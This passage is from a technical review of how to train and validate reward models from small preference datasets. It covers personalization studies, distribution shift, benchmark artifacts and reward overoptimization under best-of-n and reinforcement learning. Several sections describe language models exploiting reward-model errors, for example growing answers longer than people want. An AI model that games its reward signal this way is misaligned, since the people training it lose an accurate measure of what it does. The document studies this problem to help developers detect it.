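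2. Search for the subset of heads that gives the best verdicts on labelled examples.
3. To score a new reply, ask the model whether the reply meets the criterion, replace the activity of the chosen heads with the recorded averages, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

Accuracy on RewardBench was 76.1% with 12 examples and 77.2% with 130, so more than ten times the data added about one point. The same language model was 72.0% accurate when asked which reply was better, but scoring replies by its probability of "Yes" was no better than chance (50.1%) without examples. Most of the information about good replies was therefore already in the language model, and the examples mainly made it available in the score.

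A second test used PreferenceHack, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones that a language model has rewritten to look more attractive. Each part has 80 training pairs and 920 test pairs. In the part where the incorrect answers were made longer, the unaided model picked the correct answer only 1.4% of the time. Using the 80 training pairs raised this to 78.4%, but reversing every choice the unaided model made would have given 98.6%. The model therefore had to learn little more from the 80 pairs than that the longer answer was wrong.

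In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained a reward model on 3,000 preference pairs. A language model writes several lines of reasoning about each pair, and training raises the probability of those that end in the labelled choice relative to those that don't. If two lines of reasoning end in the labelled choice and three don't, one human judgement yields six training examples. This expansion lets the model use its existing ability to reason about replies, but it adds no new judgements.

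| Method | Training examples | Test set | Accuracy | Same language model without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Activation Reward Models* | 12 | RewardBench | 76.1% | 72.0% |
| *Activation Reward Models* | 80 | 920 pairs from PreferenceHack | 78.4% ± 2.7 | 1.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 | RewardBench | 80.4% | 65.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 | 500 medical pairs | 83.0% ± 3.3 | 51.0% |

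The margins are 95% intervals calculated from the number of test pairs alone. They don't include the variation due to the choice of training examples, which could be large with only 12 or 80 examples.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model on the same number of pairs. It scored 61.2% on RewardBench and 68.0% on the medical pairs, but only 46.7% on UltraFeedback and 44.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF. These were separate test sets, so distributional bias cannot explain the scores below 50%. The model may have learned something that favored the wrong responses on those two benchmarks, or it may have been a poor baseline. On the same two benchmarks, the untrained language model scored 62.9% and 66.4%, and GFRIEND scored 72.4% and 72.1%, so comparing GFRIEND with the untrained model gives a more cautious measure of what the 3,000 pairs added. The general-purpose pairs were also selected for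 quality from a collection of 80,000, and 3,000 is already above Gao and colleagues' threshold.

### Choosing more informative pairs

Developers can also get more from each label by choosing which replies to compare. In best-of-N data, a rater picks the best of N replies, and the training pair is that reply and one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained a linear reward model on the fixed features of an 8-billion-parameter language model. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The result is an average over three runs, tested on UltraFeedback prompts. All the labels came from another reward model, not people.

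The advantage comes from larger differences between the two replies. If we idealise the rejected reply as a separate random draw, a reply that beats a share F of all replies has a learned score of (N − 1) × log F plus a constant. A reply at the 90th percentile then scores 0.59 higher than one at the median when N is 2, and 8.8 higher when N is 16. Small errors in the weights can reverse the order when N is 2 but hardly ever when N is 16.

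The drawback of a large N is that nearly all pairs contain one of the very best replies, so the model learns little about how mediocre replies compare. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten points more accurate than N = 8. A large N is therefore mainly useful for small datasets.

Whether the method saves human effort depends on how raters find the best reply. A knockout tournament among N replies takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for 16 replies. Pukdee and colleagues give the number of comparisons as log₂ N, which is actually the number of rounds. Collecting 2,048 pairs this way would take 30,720 comparisons, far more than the 8,192 they would replace. The method saves effort only if a rater can spot the best of 16 at a glance, which may be realistic for images but not for long texts.

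### Learning one person's taste

The noise ceiling for a personal reward model depends on how consistently one person chooses, rather than on how much people agree with each other, as it does for a model of the general public. Personalization can add at most the difference between the two ceilings.

Suppose many people judge pairs like those in example B. Eighty percent prefer the reply with a worked example 60% of the time, and the other 20% prefer the reply without one 60% of the time. A shared model that always predicts the reply with a worked example would be right 56% of the time, and a perfect model of each person would be right 60% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy with limited data.

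| Model | 5 pairs per person | 20 pairs per person | Unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 56.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Fitted to each person separately | 53.7% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
| Best combination of both | 56.1% | 57.5% | 60.0% |

One person in five has the opposite taste, yet with five pairs per person, even the best possible method improves on the shared model by only 0.1 points. Training a separate model for each person makes the predictions worse. So when each person has judged only a few pairs, a failure to gain from personalization is weak evidence that people have similar tastes.

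*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports high accuracy from very few pairs. Its reward model is a language model that reads a few of a person's past choices, writes a description of that person's likely criteria for the current prompt, and scores the replies by those criteria. It first learns to do this from many other people's data. On conversations from 131 Chatbot Arena users, accuracy varied with the number of past choices as follows, with standard errors over five runs.

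| Past choices per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% ± 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% ± 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% ± 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% ± 1.6 |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the whole population, with no information about the individual, reached 67.2% ± 2.1 on the same test. It therefore took three past choices to beat this shared model. The jump from two to three is hard to explain, and the standard errors measure variation across repeated runs, not across new groups of users.

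### A null result on real people

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no such gain. Their method separates what people share from what is personal. If e is the list of 4,096 numbers by which a public reward model represents a reply, person u's score for it is

e · V(w + δᵤ).

V contains a small number of directions, usually eight. These directions and the weights w are the same for everyone, while δᵤ is the personal adjustment. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves a single shared reward model, so the difference in accuracy between the full and reduced models shows how much personal taste contributes to accuracy.

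The study used two public datasets. PRISM covers participants from 75 countries who discussed value-laden topics with chatbots, and Community Alignment covers five countries. The study included 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, and 1,029 people from PRISM, with roughly a tenth as much data per person. It split the Community Alignment data by conversation turn, so that pairs from the same turn stayed together.

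On Community Alignment, the new model was 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the public reward model it started from, which scored 64.0%. All of that gain came from the shared part. The personal adjustments changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The result was the same when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the adjustments small, or looked only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

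They also fitted the shared part to 140 people and then learned only δᵤ for each of 60 newcomers.

| Pairs from each newcomer | Shared model | With personal adjustment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The loss at five pairs may be zero, since its margin of error is larger than the loss itself. A small loss would not be surprising, because five pairs are too few to estimate eight personal weights.

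### The formatting error behind an earlier success

The method builds on Low-Rank Reward Modeling (LoRe, 2025), which also gives each person their own weights on shared directions. LoRe's published accuracies were much higher, but Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, report that an error in the released code had inflated them. The code stored each preferred reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected replies. A model could therefore tell the two apart by punctuation alone. Correcting the error reduced the held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the public reward model.

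Testing on held-out data did not reveal the error, because the test pairs had the same brackets. An ordinary permutation test would have missed it too. If the analyst shuffles the labels after the code has formatted the replies, the brackets no longer match the labels, so accuracy falls to 50% and the real score looks highly significant. Shuffling the raw labels before formatting would have revealed the error, because even random preferences would then have given an accuracy near 98%.

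The noise ceiling is another reason for caution. A ceiling of 98% would require a person judging the same pairs twice to give the same answer at least 96% of the time, and few people are likely to be that consistent about chatbot replies.

### Positive controls

A null result can mean that the data contain no signal or that the method could not have found it. A positive control helps to tell these apart. The analyst plants a known signal in the data, runs the same analysis, and checks whether it finds the signal.

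Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people with known tastes, who judged a common pool of 1,200 replies. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two of these people made opposite choices. A single shared direction was 52% accurate, while directions fitted to each person were 91% accurate. Using another person's direction instead of one's own lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average, compared with almost no drop on the two real datasets.

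The other control used the real PRISM replies. Eldagla and colleagues removed any existing preference along one direction, divided the people into two groups, and planted opposite preferences along that direction, with 15 pairs per person. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without a planted signal to 0.83 with one. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for the method to find some kinds of personal taste.

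The planted signal was very strong, however. Even at the weakest level tested, it was half the typical length of the difference between two replies' feature lists. If such a difference is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction is typically 1/64 of its length, which makes the planted signal about 32 times as large as the natural variation along its own direction. The signal was also simple, because everyone belonged to one of two groups and the 15 pairs were needed only to identify which one.

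A positive control is most informative when the planted signal is about as large as the effect the analyst hopes to find. In example B, the permutation test on 20 pairs detects an 80:20 preference about 80% of the time, but a 60:40 preference only 13% of the time. Planting only the stronger preference would make the test look reliable, even though the test usually misses the weaker one. Repeating the control at several strengths shows where detection begins to fail.

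Both controls also fail to test whether the 4,096 numbers capture the features of a text on which people's tastes differ. Eldagla and colleagues defined the planted tastes using those numbers, so the numbers were certain to contain them. Real tastes are about texts, and if the public reward model, which its developers trained to measure general quality, discards the features on which people differ, no method could recover those tastes from its numbers. Labelling real replies by a rule about the text, such as whether they contain a worked example, would test this.

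### What the null result excludes

The null result on Community Alignment is fairly precise. The test set had 9,010 pairs. If the personal adjustments changed the predicted winner in 10% of them, and the pairs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.3 percentage points. The data would then be hard to reconcile with a gain of a full point from this method, but still compatible with a gain of 0.3 points.

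It is also evidence against simple disagreements like those in the invented population above. About 135 of a typical person's 225 pairs were available for training. If people disagreed in that way, separate models trained on that many pairs per person would beat the shared model by almost four points, which would have been obvious. Large, consistent differences along a few directions in these features are therefore unlikely among the people studied.

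The method could have missed weaker tastes and tastes that depend on the situation. For example, someone may want short answers to factual questions and long ones about philosophy. A fixed personal adjustment can represent this only if the features combine topic and length in the right way. The result is much weaker evidence about PRISM and about newcomers with five or ten pairs, because even a good method could gain little from so few judgements. Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that their method found no usable personal signal in these features, not that people have no individual preferences.

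### Evidence that personalization helps

The best opposing evidence comes from a control in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They scored each person's test pairs using only the histories of eight similar users, then compared the results with those from using the person's own history.

| Information given to the model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own history | 72.7% ± 1.9 | 65.3% ± 0.6 |
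| Histories of eight similar users | 66.9% ± 1.5 | 57.7% ± 0.9 |
| None (Bradley–Terry model for the population) | 67.2% ± 2.1 | 63.3% ± 0.6 |

A person's own choices were clearly more useful than other people's. But on PRISM, the model was less accurate with other people's histories than the population model, which had no personal information. Those histories probably misled the model, so the drop of 7.7 points overstates the value of the correct history. With the correct history, the difference from the population model is 2.0 points on PRISM and 5.5 on Chatbot Arena, and some of that may come from the new model's different design and training. A cleaner comparison would give the same model no history, after training it to work without one.

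The test data also favoured personalization. Both test sets came from PersonalRewardBench, whose makers had filtered the original data for users and prompts that seemed well suited to personalization. The average gain among such users will usually be larger than among all users, which may partly explain why the two studies reach different conclusions about PRISM.

Other personalized methods did worse in the same experiments. Three earlier ones, GPO, VPL and PAL, scored between 56.7% and 58.3% on the two test sets with the smaller language model, well below the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. SynthesizeMe, which adds a written description of the person to an ordinary reward model, gained 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena and lost 0.4 on PRISM.

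The ranking changes when the two replies in each test pair are certain to differ in how well they suit the user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one reply that met a user's stated requirements and another that deliberately ignored them. GPO and VPL then beat the Bradley–Terry model by six to ten points on lifestyle questions and on society questions, but not on arts questions. The lifestyle and society categories had about 1,000 pairs each, so differences of that size are unlikely to be chance. The test works like a positive control with real text, showing that some personalized methods can pick up a strong personal signal.

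It is weaker evidence about the preferences people show in ordinary use. Human checkers rated how well the replies met the user's requirements, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones. Few natural pairs differ that much. The rejected replies were also slightly less helpful generally, which may partly explain why Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the replies, could pick the chosen reply up to 75.9% of the time without any information about the user.

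## When a validated score carries over

A cross-validated score applies to later use only if later cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Developers of small reward models often break this condition. They train on one group's preferences and serve another group, collect prompts on one subject and get prompts on others, or compare replies from one language model and then score replies from its successor. Many also use the reward model to select or produce high-scoring outputs, which changes the distribution of outputs.

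### What has to stay the same

A preference pair consists of a person, a prompt, two outputs and a choice. For a validated score to carry over to new pairs, each new pair must be a fresh draw of all four from the same population.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes between validation and use. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly on factual questions and 55% on creative tasks. Its accuracy is 71% on a dataset with 80% factual questions, but falls to 59% if 80% of later cases are creative tasks. The analyst can correct for this by weighting the two accuracies by the expected mix. But a dataset of 50 pairs would have only ten creative ones, and an accuracy from ten pairs has a standard error of about 16 points. If the dataset has no creative tasks, the analyst can't make this correction because there is no creative-task accuracy to weight.

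### New people

New people may choose differently even when the prompt and both outputs stay the same. In the invented population from the previous section, one person in five has the opposite taste in worked examples. With unlimited pairs from one person, the model of example B is 60% accurate for that person. For someone else chosen at random, its accuracy is 56% if the first person had the common taste and 44% otherwise, or 53.6% on average. More pairs from the first person can't close this gap, and cross-validating on them can't reveal it.

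The loss of accuracy can be much smaller when many people contribute to the training data. The InstructGPT reward models lost only 2.8 points on new labelers, and the shared part of the model by Eldagla and colleagues was about as accurate for new users as for known ones. In both cases, though, the new people came from the same pool as those in the training data.

### New prompts and domains

A reward model can do very well on new pairs from its own dataset and fail on a similar dataset. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of three collections of preference pairs about images. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on held-out pairs from the training collection and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100.0% on held-out POVID pairs but 47.8% on one of the other collections.

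The explanation was partly in the text. Li and colleagues repeated the training and testing without the images and lost almost nothing.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with images | with images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| text only | text only | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| with images | text only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

POVID created its rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones. A model could spot many of them by their irrelevant descriptions, without checking the image. Cross-validation on POVID would not have revealed this because every fold contains the same clue. The formatting error in LoRe's code went undetected for the same reason.

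Such clues can be hard to remove. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets to make preferred and rejected answers equally long, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. On the unfamiliar collections, the models trained with images averaged 39.5 points lower accuracy on pairs the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. The three collections also differ in how their makers labelled the pairs and which models wrote the answers, so the 23-point loss can't be attributed entirely to new prompts.

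Two reward models with similar training can also transfer differently. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two designs with the same data, loss and starting model. An explicit reward model scores a reply with a weighted sum of the language model's internal numbers. An implicit one uses the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made the reply. Across six language models, the explicit design was usually more accurate on ordinary test pairs and on replies that had been reworded or translated. On maths and code, the implicit design did as well or better. So the design that wins in cross-validation may not transfer best to a new domain.

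### Outputs from another model

Public preference datasets contain replies from many language models, but a developer who trains a language model needs the reward model to rank that model's own replies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference by training five reward models on the same prompts while varying the share whose replies came from the language model they planned to train. A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied all the labels.

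| Prompts with the language model's own replies | Accuracy on other models' replies | Accuracy on its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The reward model in the first row was 17.5 points less accurate on the language model's own replies than on other models' replies. Most of that loss probably reflects harder pairs, since replies from one model tend to resemble one another, and even the reward model in the last row reached 66.0% on them. The other 7.3 points come from training on other models' replies. Selecting the reward model with the highest accuracy on those replies would have picked the worst of the five for the intended use. Replacing a quarter of the training pairs recovered 2.9 of the 7.3 points and lowered accuracy on other models' replies by less than one point.

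The training data may also lack a whole kind of output. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that judge videos of robots, none of which had been trained on many real failures. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs the same way as human evaluators when the robot had to pick up and place an object, but only 52% to 62% when it had to use a tool. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and the predicted reward kept rising. Harder tasks may also have a lower noise ceiling, so the lack of failures in the training data may not explain the entire drop. Still, showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its agreement with people. A personal dataset that contains only good replies leaves a similar gap.

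### Why optimization is the hardest case

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling:

1. The language model writes n replies to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores each reply. We can write each score as the reply's true value plus an error.
3. The developer keeps the reply with the highest score. That reply probably has a high true value, but it probably also has a large positive error.
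4. With more replies to choose from, the winning score rises, and the error in it tends to rise too.

Cross-validation measures the error on ordinary replies, where positive and negative errors occur equally often. Selection favours the positive ones.

Gao and colleagues show that if true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, only a fixed share of a reply's lead over the average score is real. This share is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores, which equals r², where r is the correlation between scores and true values. The share can also be calculated from pairwise accuracy against the true values, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

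| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the lead |
|---|---|
| 55% | 2% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

So at 60% accuracy, nine-tenths of the winner's lead is error. Optimization is still worthwhile under these assumptions because the true value keeps rising with the score, though more slowly.

The true value can fall when errors are larger among extreme outputs. Suppose x is a reply's length in standard deviations above the average, and a person's liking for it is x − 0.3x². The person's liking increases with length until x is about 1.7, then decreases. A reward model that has learned only "longer is better" gives each reply the score x. It ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, and it has a 63% chance of ranking all the pairs in a 50-pair test correctly.

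| Replies to choose from | Average score of the winner | True gain over a random reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | −0.33 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but the true gain peaks at about 16 replies. By 10,000 replies, the developer would do better to pick one at random. Gao and colleagues report that models optimized this way have produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n because it changes the language model until it writes replies that the original would almost never have written and that no fold of the training data contains.

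### Does equal validation loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues measured this decline with their "gold" reward model in place of people. To compare amounts of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

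d(α − βd),

which rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. Reward models trained on more data reached higher gold scores and declined less, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved the gold score at all.

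They also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, even if one is large and trained on little data and the other is small and trained on plenty. If true, this would make validation much more useful. To test it, they plotted validation loss against the gold score after best-of-1,000 for models with many combinations of size and data. They describe the result as only "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

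The hypothesis can't hold for every pair of reward models. In the length example, a second model that had learned the correct curve would rank only 1% more pairs correctly than the first, yet it would never decline. The models in the experiment were more alike. They shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they may have made similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues also measured each loss on 10,000 held-out comparisons, whereas a developer with 50 pairs could not establish that two losses are equal.

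### How much optimization the data can support

A small dataset should limit how hard a developer optimizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a limit from M, the number of comparisons, and K, the divergence that the developer allows. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). More precisely, if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt, then

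average gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms come from separate arguments:

- A model that stays within a divergence of K from the original can gain at most σ√(2K). This is like picking the best of about e^K random responses, since the best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so the gain can't exceed the expected lead of the best of those 2pM.

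Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise the limit. The table converts that point into a number of replies for best-of-n.

| Relevant comparisons (pM) | Largest possible average gain | Replies at which K reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2σ | 4 |
| 5 | 2.2σ | 29 |
| 50 | 3.0σ | 270 |
| 500 | 3.7σ | 2,700 |

Fifty comparisons belong in the third row if every response is relevant to every prompt. If only one in a hundred is relevant, they belong in the first row, and there is little reason to choose among more than about four replies. Past the first row, having ten times as many comparisons makes it worthwhile to choose among about ten times as many replies, but adds less than one standard deviation to the largest possible gain.

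These figures are upper limits, and a real reward model may achieve much less. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a gain of the same order is achievable, but the proof applies only when p√(2M) is at least 4 and the developer can choose which responses to compare. Most small datasets don't meet these conditions, so the theory doesn't guarantee them a gain. With 50 comparisons, p would have to be at least 0.4. With p = 0.1, the proof requires at least 800 comparisons, and with p = 0.01 it requires at least 80,000.

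The limit is too strict for some reward models because it assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. The model in example B works because this assumption is false. If a person likes worked examples, 20 pairs contain information about every later reply that includes one. A reward model with a few good features can therefore beat the limit.

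Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then used best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 replies each. For their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Returns clearly diminish as M grows, but it's unclear from this model's results whether the square root belongs in the formula. With noise-free labels, √log M fit better than log M for the two larger models.

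The experiment provides little evidence about datasets of 50 pairs, since its smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so some of the growth they observed may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also found each peak from the judge's own scores. A developer with only human judgements can't see the peak and may go past it.

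### Does accuracy predict downstream results?

The most direct evidence comes from training language models with different reward models and asking people which of the trained models they prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with nine reward models. Each scored 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and the scores determined the preference pairs used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the trained models and three unaltered ones.

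Of all the measures tried, pairwise accuracy on human preferences best predicted the Arena results, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with those results. Using each reward model's accuracy on its weaker prompt categories raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model.

However, nine models are too few to support fine distinctions. A rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95, so the increase to 0.80 could easily be chance. That figure is also the best of many combinations of measure and category, which tends to inflate it. Even with these popular reward models, training left the language model with a slightly lower Arena score in four of the nine cases, though the differences were within the margin of error.

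*RewardBench 2* has a much larger sample for best-of-n. It used 113 reward models to choose among 16 replies to each prompt from seven standard tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. Benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result. Best-of-n is a favourable case for accuracy because it uses only the order of replies to the same prompt.

The relation was weaker in the same paper's reinforcement learning experiments, which used 17 reward models. Those with low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same performance. (Chance on most of this benchmark is 25%, because the model picks one reply out of four.) Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Good results required accuracy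 on a general benchmark, but that accuracy didn't guarantee them.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the order of scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them, because it compares the scores of replies that the language model is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the model learns little from them, even if their order is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

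A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a language model slowly if its scores are too close together. In one experiment, researchers built an artificial reward model by taking the reward that defined the correct answers and squeezing its scores together without changing their order. This model was 100% accurate, but its scores had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.630 for a reward model that was only 66% accurate on the same replies. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model. However, the experiment ran for only six epochs, and with longer training an inaccurate reward model's advantage can disappear as the language model begins to exploit its errors. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, since a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best reply.

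The useful spread also depends on the language model. If a language model already puts a worked example in almost every reply, the reward model in example B gives nearly all of its replies the same score. Training on those scores would have little effect on that language model, even though the reward model may have predicted a person's choices well.

Pairwise accuracy is measured only on replies to the same prompt, but some uses require comparisons across prompts, such as selecting the best 30% of a large collection of replies. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on rated replies. One learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its replies, and the other learned only the differences. The second version had slightly higher pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%, but the replies it selected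 had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

They also took six existing reward models and subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score. This kept the order of replies to each prompt the same but lowered the average rating of the selected replies by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Random selection averaged 2.83 and selection by the original scores averaged 3.20 to 3.33, so the largest drop removed about two-thirds or more of the advantage over random selection. In a preliminary experiment, however, fine-tuning a language model on the better selection made no detectable difference. For filtering data, ratings like those in example A have an advantage over preference pairs because they contain information about each prompt's level.

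### Which tests a small project can afford

Held-out accuracy is still an easy and sensible way to reject reward models. A model that can't rank ordinary pairs from its own dataset is unlikely to rank harder or stranger ones, and the low scorers in *RewardBench 2* did give poor results. Razin and colleagues argue only that reward models with the same accuracy can differ in how well they train a language model. Accuracy can also rank candidates when the differences are large and the test replies come from the right language model. With 50 pairs, a three-point difference is no reason to prefer one model over another.

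A high score should lead to further tests, several of which need no new judgements.

| Test | Problem it can reveal | New judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model again without the prompt, or with length alone | clues left by the way the dataset was made | none |
| Hold out one topic at a time | losses on new kinds of prompt | none |
| Reword the replies and score them again | dependence on particular words | a few, to check the rewording |
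| Score many new replies to each prompt | too little spread for reinforcement learning | none |
| Ask a second person to judge some of the pairs | a taste specific to the first person | about 50 |
| Compare the highest-scoring of n replies with a random one | errors that selection favours | about 50 to 100 |

The first test is a quick version of the text-only check by Li and colleagues. If accuracy hardly changes without the prompt, the model may not be using the prompt to judge whether a reply answers it.

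If money allows only one new round of judgements, the last test is usually the best choice. The developer has the language model write, say, 16 replies to each new prompt, then shows a person the highest-scoring reply and a random one, unlabelled and in random order. This tests the reward model on new prompts, on the right model's outputs and under selection at once. It also takes fewer judgements than measuring accuracy again. If values and errors are normally distributed, a reward model with 60% accuracy on random pairs picks a reply that beats a random one about 65% of the time. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a 65% win rate takes about 85 judgements, while detecting 60% accuracy takes 194.

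The result applies only to the amount of selection tested. In the length example, the winner beats a random reply about 90% of the time when n is 16 but only 53% when n is 1,000. A developer who plans to use a larger n, or reinforcement learning, has to test at that strength and stop if the win rate falls.

The new judgements can then help train the next reward model, but not test it. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh judgements in each, raises the final true score by an amount proportional to log k. Retraining reduces the decline caused by unfamiliar outputs, but it doesn't remove the part of the reward model's overestimate that comes from ordinary noise.
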